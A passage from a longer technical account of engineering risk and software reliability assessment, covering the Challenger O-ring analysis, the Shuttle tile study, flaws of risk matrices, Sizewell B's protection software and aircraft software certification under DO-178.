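Each booster had three of these "field joints", six per flight. Crews had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 earlier flights, and inspectors had found erosion of the first O-ring in 7 of the 138 joints. According to a briefing chart that NASA published with the Rogers Commission's evidence, the count was 6 of 171, and the first ring had sealed effectively every time. These counts put the average at about 4 or 5%, but erosion was much more common at low temperatures. It occurred on all four flights whose joints were colder than 65°F (18°C), and on only 2 of the 19 warmer ones.

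The forecast for Challenger's joints was 31°F (about −1°C), 22 degrees Fahrenheit colder than on any earlier flight. The night before the launch, NASA and Thiokol staff discussed it in a three-hour teleconference. The University of Waterloo uses the episode to teach students the danger of judging a trend from part of the data. The flights with damaged field joints, counting those where gas had blown past an O-ring without eroding it, had launched at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which shows little pattern. But the 16 undamaged flights had all launched at 66°F or warmer.

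After the accident, the committee worked through the case as an example of how NASA could rank its critical items. The National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* uses logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how the probability of a yes-or-no event changes with a measured condition. If p is the probability that a given joint's first ring erodes and t is the joint temperature in °F, the fitted equation, at the leak-test pressure that crews used for Challenger, is:

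ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

The analysts chose the coefficients that made the observed pattern of damage most probable. The equation gives a probability of erosion per joint of about 3% at 70°F, 33% at 53°F and 95% at 31°F. Because there were few data, the 90% confidence interval at 31°F is wide, from 50% to 100%. The interval for the temperature coefficient, from −0.28 to −0.06, excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the effect of cold. The pressure used to test the joints for leaks had no significant effect.

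Erosion alone does not destroy a Shuttle, so the analysts multiplied a chain of probabilities:

| Step, given the ones before | Evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The first ring erodes at 31°F | Regression on 23 flights | 0.95 |
| Hot gas blows past it | 7 of 24 eroded rings | 0.29 |
| The second ring erodes | 2 of 7 cases | 0.29 |
| The second ring fails | No failure yet observed | Left open |

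The last step required engineering judgment. The committee noted that a Thiokol engineer had written in 1985 that it would be a "jump ball" whether a field joint held in such a case. If the chance was one in four, the probability of failure would be about 2% for each joint and about 11% for at least one of the six. Under that assumption, the 90% interval runs from 1% to 12%. Even its lower end is 1,000 times the managers' figure for the whole vehicle.

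Bruce Hoadley, a member of the committee, published a fuller analysis in 1989 with Siddhartha Dalal and Edward Fowlkes. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F, and about 2% if NASA had waited until the joints reached 60°F.

These calculations used only data that NASA had before the launch, but the people who made them already knew which joint had failed and suspected the cold. They also extrapolated the curve far below the temperature of the coldest previous flight. The Thiokol engineers had reached the right conclusion without such calculations. On a chart that night, they warned that cold rings would take longer to seal and that the second ring might then fail to seal at all. The Rogers Commission blamed the launch decision largely on poor communication, so it would be wrong to attribute the crew's deaths to a missing calculation. But a figure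 of 13% would have been harder to dismiss than a concern about "timing", and managers could have weighed it against a day's delay.

Feynman found that NASA officials had misused the one number they did have. They spoke of a "safety factor of three" because hot gas had eaten only a third of the way to the depth at which an O-ring failed in tests. He compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The designers had meant the rings not to erode at all, so any erosion meant that they did not understand the joint. NASA had also fitted a formula to measurements of erosion depth, but those measurements differed from the curve by as much as a factor of two in either direction.

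### The heat-shield tiles

After Challenger, NASA funded several risk studies. The best known examined the roughly 25,000 black tiles glued to the orbiter's aluminium skin to protect it from the heat of re-entry. Paté-Cornell (2004), in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, recounts how she and her student Paul Fischbeck carried out the study. If a tile came off, the skin beneath could melt, the airflow could tear off neighbouring tiles, and hot gas could reach what lay behind the skin. The two therefore mapped how hot each area of the orbiter became, how often debris struck it, how strongly the air pulled at it, and how critical the equipment beneath it was.

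No tile had ever caused an accident, so the study drew on smaller events from the first 33 flights. Maps of debris strikes showed a cluster under the right wing, which the analysts traced to insulating foam coming off the external tank. Paté-Cornell also talked to the technicians at Kennedy Space Center. Maintenance crews had found a few tiles that were barely attached, although such tiles could still pass the standard pull test. The technicians worked under time pressure and earned less than other technicians, so experienced people left. At least one technician had spat into the glue to make it set faster, which could weaken the bond later.

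The study estimated that tile failure would destroy an orbiter about once in 1,000 flights, which was roughly a tenth of the total risk of losing one. About 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the tile risk. NASA's procedures called for detailed inspection of 10% of the tiles before each flight. A random 10% would cover about 10% of the tile risk, while the most critical 10% would cover at least 57%. An FMEA could have rated a tile critical, but it could not have produced this comparison.

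Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck delivered their report in December 1990. They proposed easing the maintenance schedule, testing the most critical tiles by hand, and improving the foam so that less of it came loose. Kennedy adopted the map for its inspections, and NASA raised the technicians' pay. But the Johnson Space Center, which set the maintenance procedures, decided the study did not justify changing them, and the foam stayed as it was. Paté-Cornell recalls that one reviewer rejected the study because it was not based on "data", by which he meant missions that failed because of tiles.

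NASA also thought the estimate was too high and had a contractor redo it. The original study had counted weakly attached tiles, but the contractor counted tiles lost in flight. Only one had been lost in 68 flights, so the estimate fell to one in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, it rose back to about one in 1,000. A few rare events can change such an estimate a lot, and the weak bonds that technicians kept finding were more plentiful evidence.

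On 1 February 2003 the orbiter Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam from the external tank had hit the left wing during launch. By Paté-Cornell's own account, NASA asked her for a copy of her report the day after the accident, having lost its own. Her study had identified the source of the debris 12 years earlier, but it did not predict the accident. The foam struck the wing's leading edge, which is made of reinforced carbon and which the study had mostly left out. Spaceflight Now reports from the official findings that NASA's model for judging damage from debris was also inadequate.

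### What a risk matrix hides

Most organisations that want to rank risks without calculating them use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The user picks a word for each, such as "unlikely" and "severe", and reads a priority from the cell where they meet. In 1987 NASA proposed a similar scheme for sorting its critical items, and a National Research Council committee objected to it. Suppose two failures could each kill the crew. The first is likely to occur but unlikely to become a disaster, and the second is unlikely to occur but likely to become one. These descriptions don't show which is worse. With the committee's illustrative numbers, the first has a 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, chance of killing the crew, and the second has a 0.00001 × 0.5, or one in 200,000, chance, so the first is 20 times as likely to kill them. The committee also noticed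 that "very unlikely" seemed to mean about one in a million in one column and one in 100 in another.

Defining the words with numbers does not solve the problem, because every cell still covers a range of risks. For example, a simple matrix might split likelihood at 50% a year and cost at $500,000, then rank a failure as high if it is high on both scales, medium if it is high on one, and low if it is high on neither.

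| Failure | Chance in a year | Cost | Matrix rating | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | $50,000 | Medium | $35,000 |
| B | 40% | $400,000 | Low | $160,000 |
| C | 5% | $700,000 | Medium | $35,000 |

Failure B costs more than four times as much on average as either of the others, but it is ranked last. An owner who dreads a $700,000 loss might reasonably put C first, but has no good reason to put A ahead of B. Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, showed in 2008 that a matrix can do worse than ranking at random when frequent failures tend to be mild and severe failures tend to be rare, as is usual in equipment that people have taken care to make safe. A finer grid makes the errors smaller, but two risks just either side of a boundary will always look more different than they are.

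NASA's severity categories were also a poor guide to risk. Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe two trial PRAs done after Challenger, one of the Shuttle's auxiliary power units and one of part of its main propulsion system. A few critical items accounted for most of the risk, and items rated below Criticality 1 contributed as much as 30% of it. The studies also found several important accident scenarios that earlier analyses had missed. Adding another backup power unit did not always improve safety, because each added unit could also leak hydrazine, a fuel that can burn or explode.

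People who use matrices can fairly reply that a matrix is meant for sorting a long list and prompting engineers to discuss it. Nobody can run a regression on each of 4,686 items, and most of them do not need one. An FMEA also lists the failures from which a PRA can start. The Shuttle was a poor test of qualitative methods because NASA often failed to follow its own. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* found that safety staff frequently accepted critical risks "without qualitative or quantitative support". Managers also overrode the joint's Criticality 1 rating, which was a correct qualitative judgment.

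Quantifying risk does not stop managers from getting the answer they want. NASA required its analysts to use the figure of one in 100,000 for the boosters, and the contractor who reduced the tile estimate to one in 3,000 was doing a quantified risk assessment for a client that thought the first result too high. But an outsider can find the fault more easily in a number than in a rationale that calls a design adequate. Feynman could compare the booster figure with 121 failures in 2,900 launches, and Paté-Cornell could point to the contractor's decision to count lost tiles and not loose ones.

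The National Research Council committee recommended PRA "at the earliest possible date", but warned NASA not to let numerical analysis overrule sound technical judgment. To deal with pressure, it told NASA to give the power of approval to people outside the Shuttle programme. At the time, the company that built the orbiters also prepared the evidence for certifying them, and IBM both wrote the Shuttle's software and carried out the "independent" tests of it.

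## Sizewell B: how much reliability can be shown for protection software

Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast, is Britain's only pressurised water reactor, the type that failed at Three Mile Island. When its operator, Nuclear Electric, sought permission to run it in the early 1990s, regulators and engineers argued about one computer program. The program reads instruments around the reactor and shuts it down when the readings show that an accident may be starting. The regulators had to decide how often the program might fail to shut the reactor down. A flawed program shows no damage before it fails, unlike the O-rings that NASA's inspectors could check for erosion after each flight.

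### Licensing 100,000 lines of code

Westinghouse, an American manufacturer, supplied the program, which had about 100,000 lines according to Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000). It ran on four channels, two of which had to agree before the system acted. Four channels protect a plant against a broken sensor or circuit, but not against a mistake in the program, because every copy makes the same mistake at the same moment. Nuclear Electric therefore added a much simpler backup protection system, built from fixed wiring with no software. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records a minister's assurance to Parliament that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate would not let the software operate until Nuclear Electric had made an acceptable safety case.

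The original requirement was a pfd no worse than one in 10,000. To support it, Nuclear Electric pointed to the care taken in development and had analysts examine the code with MALPAS, a tool that checks a program mathematically without running it. Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*, calls the analysis retrospective because the analysts began with code that already existed. It was the largest exercise of its kind attempted until then, according to Littlewood, but the analysts could not analyse some of the more complex parts of the code. Nuclear Electric's engineers also worked to show that the program stored in the memory chips matched the source code.

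Engineers also tested the running system. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes tests on a representative set of the equipment, using a rig from Rolls-Royce and Associates. The tests were intensive, but the mix of situations they covered did not match the mix the reactor would face in service, so nobody could convert the results into a failure probability.

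Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) report in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the nuclear industry's experts could not agree that the evidence justified one in 10,000, but did accept one in 1,000. Reviewers went back to the safety case for the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because Nuclear Electric could claim more for the wired system than it had. The regulators then accepted the program on the evidence of good development and code analysis.

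The division of work between the two systems can be put in numbers. In a retrospective article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, give the requirement for Sizewell B's protection system as one failure in ten million demands, presumably meaning both systems together. If the program fails once in 1,000 demands, the wired system may then fail on only one in 10,000 of the demands that the program misses. (The real argument was more complicated, since the wired system covers fewer kinds of accident.)

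The target made this review possible. If Westinghouse had only been required to follow good practice, the experts could still have had doubts about the software, but nobody could have said how much the wired system needed to make up for. The experts arrived at the figure of one in 1,000 by judgment, not by calculating it from the evidence.

### Whether a program can have a failure probability

Many engineers reject such figures altogether. Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that a program's reliability can only be 1 or 0, because it either contains a fault or does not. Mechanical parts corrode, crack from fatigue or leave the factory slightly out of shape, and engineers can measure how often each of these happens, but nothing like this happens to a program.

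Bev Littlewood, a statistician at City University in London, has argued for decades that this confuses the fault with the failure. The fault is always present, but nobody knows in advance which conditions trigger it or when they will next arise. Suppose a protection program mishandles a small pipe leak whenever a particular temperature sensor is out of service for maintenance. The program will respond the same way every time, but nobody can be certain when a leak will coincide with the maintenance, and that date matters to the plant's owner. Pai's calculation for the airfield sign detector uses the same idea.

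The reply is sound, although the figure holds only for a particular setting, as with the forklift camera. Bishop and colleagues add that uncertainty about the world, such as when the next leak will coincide with maintenance, should be kept apart from the assessor's uncertainty about the true pfd. The assessor can only be more or less confident that the pfd lies below some limit, so a claim of "one in 1,000" is incomplete without a level of confidence. IEC 61508 has the same gap, because it sets a failure band for each SIL but does not specify how confident anyone must be that a system falls within it.

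### How many clean tests a claim needs

The simplest way to fill in the other half is to test the program on a run of demands and count the failures. Let p be the pfd. If the demands are independent, the probability that the program passes one is 1 − p, and the probability that it passes all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now suppose that the assessor wants to claim, with confidence C, that the pfd is below p. The claim is reasonable if a program as bad as p would have been unlikely to pass every test, that is, if

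(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). For small p this is close to −ln(1 − C) / p, which is about 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. This is the rule used earlier for hours of forklift operation, with demands in place of hours.

| Claimed pfd | Clean demands, 95% confidence | Clean demands, 99% confidence | Years to collect the 99% figure at two demands a year |
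|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 230 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 23,000 |

A reactor might plausibly face two demands a year, so no operator can collect this evidence by waiting, and testers have to simulate the demands. They did this for Sizewell B after the reactor had its licence. Bishop and colleagues, including Littlewood, report that the results supported a failure probability of one in 1,000 per demand with high confidence. Littlewood had earlier mentioned the Sizewell test in the same sentence as the 46,000 demands needed to support one in 10,000. Both accounts cite the same 1995 paper, and one in 1,000 is the safer figure to rely on.

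Ladkin's conditions for hours of operation also apply to demands: unchanged software, a realistic operational profile and reliable detection of every failure. Testers who choose mostly large pipe breaks learn little about small leaks, and failures are hard to detect when the correct response to a complicated demand is uncertain. The demands must also be independent of one another.

Keeping the software unchanged is the hardest condition to meet, because programmers repair each fault that the tests reveal, and a repair may introduce another. Littlewood would therefore restart the count after every repair. Statisticians have models that extrapolate from a history of failures and repairs, but each further gain in reliability takes more testing. In one command-and-control system, testing had taken 22 times as long as the average time between failures after the 40th failure, and 70 times as long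 after the 130th. Testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In a study of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that these difficulties limit what anyone can demonstrate before a system enters service. If a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, an assessor with no prior opinion can claim only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000. The assessor could claim an even chance of a million hours after the same test only if they already believed, before the test, that the program would run that long.

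They then looked for evidence strong enough to justify such a belief and found none. If a development method has succeeded in each of n earlier projects, and the assessor has no other information, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. A mathematical proof applies to a written description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence helps somewhat, but not by the factors of thousands that some industries need. Civil aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours prompted the article. They advised designing plants so that no single program has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidance at the time followed the same principle and never assumed a pfd better than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

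Readers have since quoted one in 10,000 as a law of nature, which Littlewood and Strigini say they never claimed. In 2011 they wrote that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the number of tests was no longer the main obstacle. Running more tests does not reduce the remaining doubt about whether the simulator and the failure detector are correct. Meanwhile, requirements had become harder to meet. The protection system of the UK EPR, a proposed new British reactor design, needed a pfd of one in a billion, 100 times stricter than Sizewell B's.

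### The dispute over Annex D

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 uses this arithmetic to list how many failure-free demands or hours of operation an existing program needs for each SIL. The annex is non-binding guidance, but it is attractive to a company that has years of service logs for an existing operating system and wants to use it in a safety product.

Such companies worried Peter Ladkin and Littlewood enough that they proposed replacing the annex. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) cites assessors' reports that many developers want to "put in the numbers" and read off a SIL. In a typical case, a client has logged 100 million hours without a failure for an operating system, about twice what the formula requires for SIL 3 at 99% confidence. The logs still don't justify the claim, because an operating system that runs for months carries information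 in its memory from one hour to the next, so the hours are not independent trials. Only a whole run from start-up to shut-down might count as a trial, and the exact sequence of events in one run will almost certainly never occur again.

They also explain why the future mix of demands has to be identical to the past one, not just similar. In some industrial software, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode in which the program stops doing its safety job. The supplier's logs contain no such combination, because no ordinary user entered it. A new customer whose equipment occasionally produces it will see failures that never occurred in millions of hours of earlier use. In another case, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but the software soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

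Daniels and Tudor replied in 2022 that the whole approach is unsound. They reject the assumption that a program, like a tossed coin, has the same chance of success each time. They imagine a program that adds one to a counter at each run and gives a wrong answer when the counter passes its limit of 65,535 and returns to zero. The program succeeds 65,535 times, so an observer grows very confident just before it fails. A program that mishandles 29 February could run for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016 without a fault and fail the next day. Running a million copies for an hour each gives the same total running time as running one copy for a million hours, but it gives no evidence about what happens in the second hour.

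The formula's claim about the average holds in the example of the counter. After 65,535 clean runs, it supports a failure probability below about one in 14,000 at 99% confidence, and the program's long-run average is one in 65,536. But an average is the wrong measure if failures follow a schedule. Four protection channels that started counting together would all fail on the same run, so four would be no safer than one against this fault.

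The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Daniels and Tudor allow that the assumption may hold for a simple interlock that keeps nothing in memory. Ladkin and Littlewood's condition is slightly broader. They let the program use memory during a demand, for instance to work out how fast a temperature is rising, as long as it returns to a known starting state before the next demand, as many reactor protection systems do. Both pairs would therefore reject the operating-system logs. A program like Sizewell's, tested on separate simulated demands, is the kind of case Ladkin and Littlewood think the formula suits. The forklift camera is a poor fit because successive video frames are nearly identical, so an hour of film contains far fewer independent tests than frames.

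Even the annex's table needs checking. It lists ten times as many failure-free demands as the formula requires to enter a SIL band, because it uses the strictest figure in the band. In the copy printed by Daniels and Tudor, the row for SIL 1 in continuous use also lists fewer hours for 99% confidence than for 95%. This cannot be right, but a developer who only looked up the number would not notice.

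People still disagree about what to do instead. Daniels and Tudor recommend formal methods, such as formal proof, backed by testing. Their evidence includes a trial on car software in which researchers planted 48 errors. Human reviewers, a commercial tool and a tool made by Tudor's company, D-RisQ, all found the 48. D-RisQ's tool also found one that nobody had planted and worked 60 to 80% faster. These results support using the tool, but they don't show how often software checked with it fails in service, which a regulator with a limit on pfd needs to know. Daniels and Tudor also say that unsafe requirements cause most software-related accidents, and proving that a program meets its requirements does not help if the requirements are unsafe.

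### Perfection or a low failure rate

The dispute reflects a disagreement about what safety evidence shows. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, distinguish a "statistical" school, which runs a program in realistic conditions to estimate how often it fails, from a "perfectionist" school, which tries to become confident that the program contains no faults. Careful development, inspection and proof all serve the perfectionist aim. The engineers they knew who built or approved life-critical software thought of an extra review as raising the chance that no dangerous fault was left, not as lowering a failure rate.

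Both aims fit into one equation. Let q be the probability that the program is perfect, meaning free of any fault that matters, and let p be its pfd if it is not. The probability that it gets through T demands without failing is

q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ᵀ

Over a reactor's thirty-year life, with two demands a year (T = 60), a pfd of one in 1,000 gives a 94% chance of no failure even if q is zero, so the statistical argument is enough. For a type of airliner that makes 3.6 million flights, a failure probability of one in ten million per flight gives only a 70% chance of no failure, and no test can show a probability that low. If an assessor could justify a 90% chance of perfection, the chance of no failure would be at least 90% for any number of flights, so the argument for perfection is more useful when exposure is long.

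Perfectionists still need realistic tests, because q doesn't measure how bad the program is if it is faulty. The first Space Shuttle software had a start-up fault that would appear more than once in 100 attempts. The guidance system of the European rocket Ariane 5 had a fault that was certain to destroy the rocket's first flight, and a single realistic test would have exposed it.

The harder problem is to justify a value for q. *Taking Software Seriously*, an opinion piece by Ladkin (2005), gave 0.04 defects per thousand lines as one of the best documented results, for a smart-card project finished in 1999. At that rate a program as long as Sizewell's would contain about four defects, although some might be harmless. Perfection is believable for a program that compares one reading with a limit and sends one signal. Bertolino and Strigini wanted companies to collect statistics on how often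 each checking method misses a fault. Thirteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

The layout of Sizewell B, a complex program with a simple backup, suggests a way to use both kinds of claim. Littlewood proposed giving the program a probability of failure on demand (pfd) and the backup a probability of perfection. In the worst case, an imperfect backup fails on exactly the demands where the program fails, so the plant loses protection only if the program fails and the backup is imperfect. If the program's pfd is one in 10,000 and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the worst-case probability of losing protection on a demand is their product, one in a million, which no feasible test could show directly.

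Multiplying two probabilities is valid only if the events are independent, and the pumps showed how wrong that assumption can be. Multiplying two pfds would be a mistake here too, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that two separately written programs never fail on nine demands out of ten, and each independently fails on 10% of the remaining, difficult ones. Each has a pfd of one in 100, but both fail together once in 1,000 demands, ten times as often as multiplying the pfds would predict. In a 1986 experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, separately written programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Whether the backup contains a fault, however, does not change from one demand to the next, so a difficult demand cannot make a fault more likely to be present. That makes independence more plausible,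 but an assessor would still have to justify the 1%.

### Reasoning from a single stated belief

Probabilities such as the 1% come from judgment, which assessors usually combine with test results through Bayesian inference. The assessor writes down how likely each possible pfd seems before the tests, then revises these probabilities according to how well each pfd predicts the results. But few experts can honestly give a probability for every possible pfd.

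Bishop and colleagues introduced a method, now known as conservative Bayesian inference, that requires much less from the expert, who states only one belief, such as "I am 99% sure that the pfd is below one in 2,000". The method then uses the most pessimistic complete set of beliefs consistent with that statement, so nobody can accuse the assessor of choosing convenient assumptions about the expert's other beliefs.

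Before any tests, the most pessimistic reading is that there is a 99% probability that the pfd is exactly one in 2,000 and a 1% probability that the program always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01, or about one in 95, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. This undermines an argument reported from the Sizewell B discussions, where people seemed to say that they were reasonably confident of one in 10,000 and could therefore treat one in 1,000 as certain. They would have needed 99.91% confidence in the stronger figure to justify that step.

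A few clean tests lower the worst case sharply, since a program that always fails cannot pass one. After 50 clean demands, it falls from about one in 95 to about one in 1,750. More tests can never bring it below the original one in 2,000 unless the expert also gives some probability to the program being perfect. The result is useful to a regulator because it separates what the expert believed from what the tests added.

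The calculation assumes independent tests. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examined what happens if the assessor is not sure of that. In their baseline example, an assessor is 75% confident that the pfd is no worse than one in 100,000 and wants to show that it is below one in 10,000. As clean tests accumulate, worst-case confidence first rises and then falls, because a very long run of successes starts to suggest that the tests are all alike or that the failure detector is broken. Even a program with a pfd of one in 100,000 would have only about a one in 22,000 chance of passing a million independent tests, whereas with identical tests or a broken detector, a poor program would be as likely to pass a million tests as to pass one.

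Confidence levels off instead of declining if the assessor thinks the program may be perfect, because a perfect program passes any number of tests. With a 70% prior probability of perfection and a 10% probability that successive results tend to repeat each other, the worst-case confidence approaches 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%, and further testing does not improve it. To reach 99%, the assessor would first have to cut the 10% doubt to about 0.7% by checking how the tests were chosen and how failures were detected. Standards-aligned engineers already do this sort of work.

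An owner may care less about the pfd than about whether the system will get through its working life. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) give a general formula for the lowest probability of surviving a stated number of future demands, given the assessor's beliefs about a few ranges of pfd and a record of past successes and failures. If an assessor is 90% sure that the pfd is at most one in 10,000, and the reactor will face 60 demands, the worst-case chance of surviving them all is about 89% with no tests and about 99.4% after 4,600 demands without a failure. The formula again assumes independent demands. They also stress that a set of beliefs is pessimistic only for a particular question, so an assessor cannot work out the worst case for the pfd and reuse it for the lifetime.

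This kind of mathematics guards against overconfidence in the calculation, but not against an expert being 90% sure without good reason. For Sizewell B, nobody had recorded such a figure for a later reviewer to question.

### What nuclear regulators ask for now

After Sizewell B, an official study group chaired by Littlewood recommended that regulators define how much confidence a safety case needs. During its discussions, someone proposed supplementing the British test of "as low as reasonably practicable" with a second test, "as confident as reasonably practicable". Bishop and colleagues noted in 2011 that regulators had not adopted this second test in that form.

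The regulators instead adopted a case in two parts. The first, production excellence, covers how well the supplier developed the system, judged against standards. The second, independent confidence-building, requires people outside the supplier's organisation to examine the finished software and the test programme. If assessors find a weakness in the development, the operator must add measures to address it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the inspectorate's successor, gives its inspectors detailed advice in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which made no technical changes to the previous issue.

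EDF Energy, which operates Britain's nuclear power stations, describes in 2024 slides how it applies this approach. For production excellence, it assesses the manufacturer's processes against the first three parts of IEC 61508. For the second part of the case, it or its agent chooses from a list that includes code analysis, records of earlier use, commissioning tests and statistical testing, in which a computer draws random demands from a stated distribution. The company's engineers had already used statistical testing on a replacement data-processing system at Dungeness B. According to Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software*, the MALPAS analysis planned for the new reactors at Hinkley Point C would be larger than any before it, including Sizewell B's.

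The scheme mixes the two schools, since production excellence is perfectionist evidence and statistical testing measures a failure rate. But an operator can choose other checks from the list instead of statistical testing, and the pfd in its safety case might then rest on judgment, as Nuclear Electric's did when its reactor got its licence.

Both parts would be hard to apply to a trained model, for the same reasons that neither half of IEC 61508 fits one. In September 2024, ONR, the NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission jointly published principles for AI in nuclear applications. They start from the engineering principles that already govern nuclear plants, and call for more caution the more serious the consequences of an AI failure would be and the more autonomy the AI has. They offer no method for calculating the probability that an AI component will fail. Designers are to assume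 that the component can be wrong, and to surround it with conventional safeguards that keep the plant safe when it is. This is close to the arrangement at Sizewell B, where a simple wired system made up for the reliability that nobody could show for a complicated program.

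## Aircraft software: assurance without failure rates

A fault in the software that moves a passenger jet's control surfaces can destroy the aircraft and kill everyone on board. American and European regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that none occurs in the service life of an aircraft type. They usually express this as one failure in a billion flight hours, which is the strict end of the SIL 4 band. Aircraft makers use this figure when they combine the failure rates of sensors, wiring and computers. For the software itself, the developer has to show that it met a list of objectives, which is longer when a fault could do more harm, and regulators don't ask for a failure rate.

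### Where one in a billion comes from

In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2011) derives the figure of one failure in a billion hours in two ways. The first supposes that 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in all, and that each aircraft has ten systems that can each fail catastrophically in ten ways. If none of those 100 failures is to happen in ten million hours, each can be allowed about once in a billion hours. The second uses the accident record. Aircraft built before software took over many functions had about one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Dividing that rate among 100 kinds of failure again gives one in a billion hours for each.

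Modern fleets are much larger than the one in this example. If a type flew 100 million hours and each of the 100 failures were exactly as likely as the limit allows, its operators should expect ten catastrophes. Regulators call the numerical limit an aid to engineering judgment, and they also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, regardless of its probability.

The maker of a new aircraft judges how bad each possible failure would be. That category sets both the tolerable rate and the level of assurance for any software involved:

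| Worst effect of the failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot fly on and land safely | 10⁻⁹ | A | 66 |
| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a crew too burdened to rely on | 10⁻⁷ | B | 65 |
| Major: reduced control or more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | C | 57 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 28 |
| None | No limit | E | None |

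The objectives come from DO-178B, which the American standards body RTCA published in 1992. Its 2011 successor, DO-178C, made few changes to the core text and has 71 objectives at Level A.

### What Level A requires

The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, code, testing and record-keeping. Reviewers check that each system requirement leads to software requirements, that these lead to code, and that all the code serves some requirement. People outside the development team must do some of the checking, and more of it at the higher levels. Developers choose their own methods, whereas IEC 61508 has tables of recommended techniques.

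One of the most demanding objectives, modified condition/decision coverage, applies only at Level A. It requires tests which show that each condition in a rule can change the outcome by itself. For example, a rule might allow the ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wing to slow an aircraft after landing, to deploy only when sensors on both main landing gear legs register weight. This rule needs three tests, with weight on both legs, on the left leg only and on the right leg only. Two tests would be enough to see the spoilers both deploy and stay down, but not to show that each sensor can change the outcome. A rule with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024. Testers write the tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests exercised, so code that no requirement calls for shows up as untested.

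A program can pass all three tests and still contribute to an accident. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw. According to Daniels and Tudor, its spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late because the specification required weight on both legs. The software followed its specification exactly. Rushby concluded from incident reports that practically all failures of flight software come from bad requirements and none from programming errors.

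IEC 61508 ties each integrity level to a band of failure rates, but the committee that wrote DO-178C refused to do the same. Daniels and Tudor quote its warning that developing software to a given level does not imply any failure rate, so analysts cannot use the levels the way they use hardware failure rates. The committee also considered models that predict reliability from a program's structure or from how quickly testers find defects. It gave no guidance on these models because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

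Nobody has shown why 57 objectives should suit a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours and 66 a limit of one in a billion hours. Rushby calls this a conundrum, and it resembles Ladkin's objection to IEC 61508.

### Why nobody can test to one in a billion

The best defence of the committee's refusal comes from Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center. They presented it in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) and expanded it in a journal article, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They examined the ways of quantifying software reliability and found that each needs an impossible amount of testing.

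The simplest way to estimate a program's failure rate is to run the finished program, without looking inside it, until it fails. Butler and Finelli took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. One copy would need about 1.14 million years on average to produce a single failure. Ten copies would need 114,155 years, as would one copy if the target were one failure in a billion hours. Even 10,000 copies would need 114 years. One failure is also too few for a precise estimate, and fault-tolerant flight computers cost so much that testers rarely have more than ten.

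Testing is more practical for systems that receive inputs less often. A flight-control program has to read its inputs about ten times a second, or 360,000 times in a ten-hour flight, so its chance of failure on each reading must be no more than about three in 10¹⁵. For a system that received one input a day, testers could show that it met the same target in 16 months if they could run ten cases a second. This is why testing with simulated demands was feasible for Sizewell B's protection program.

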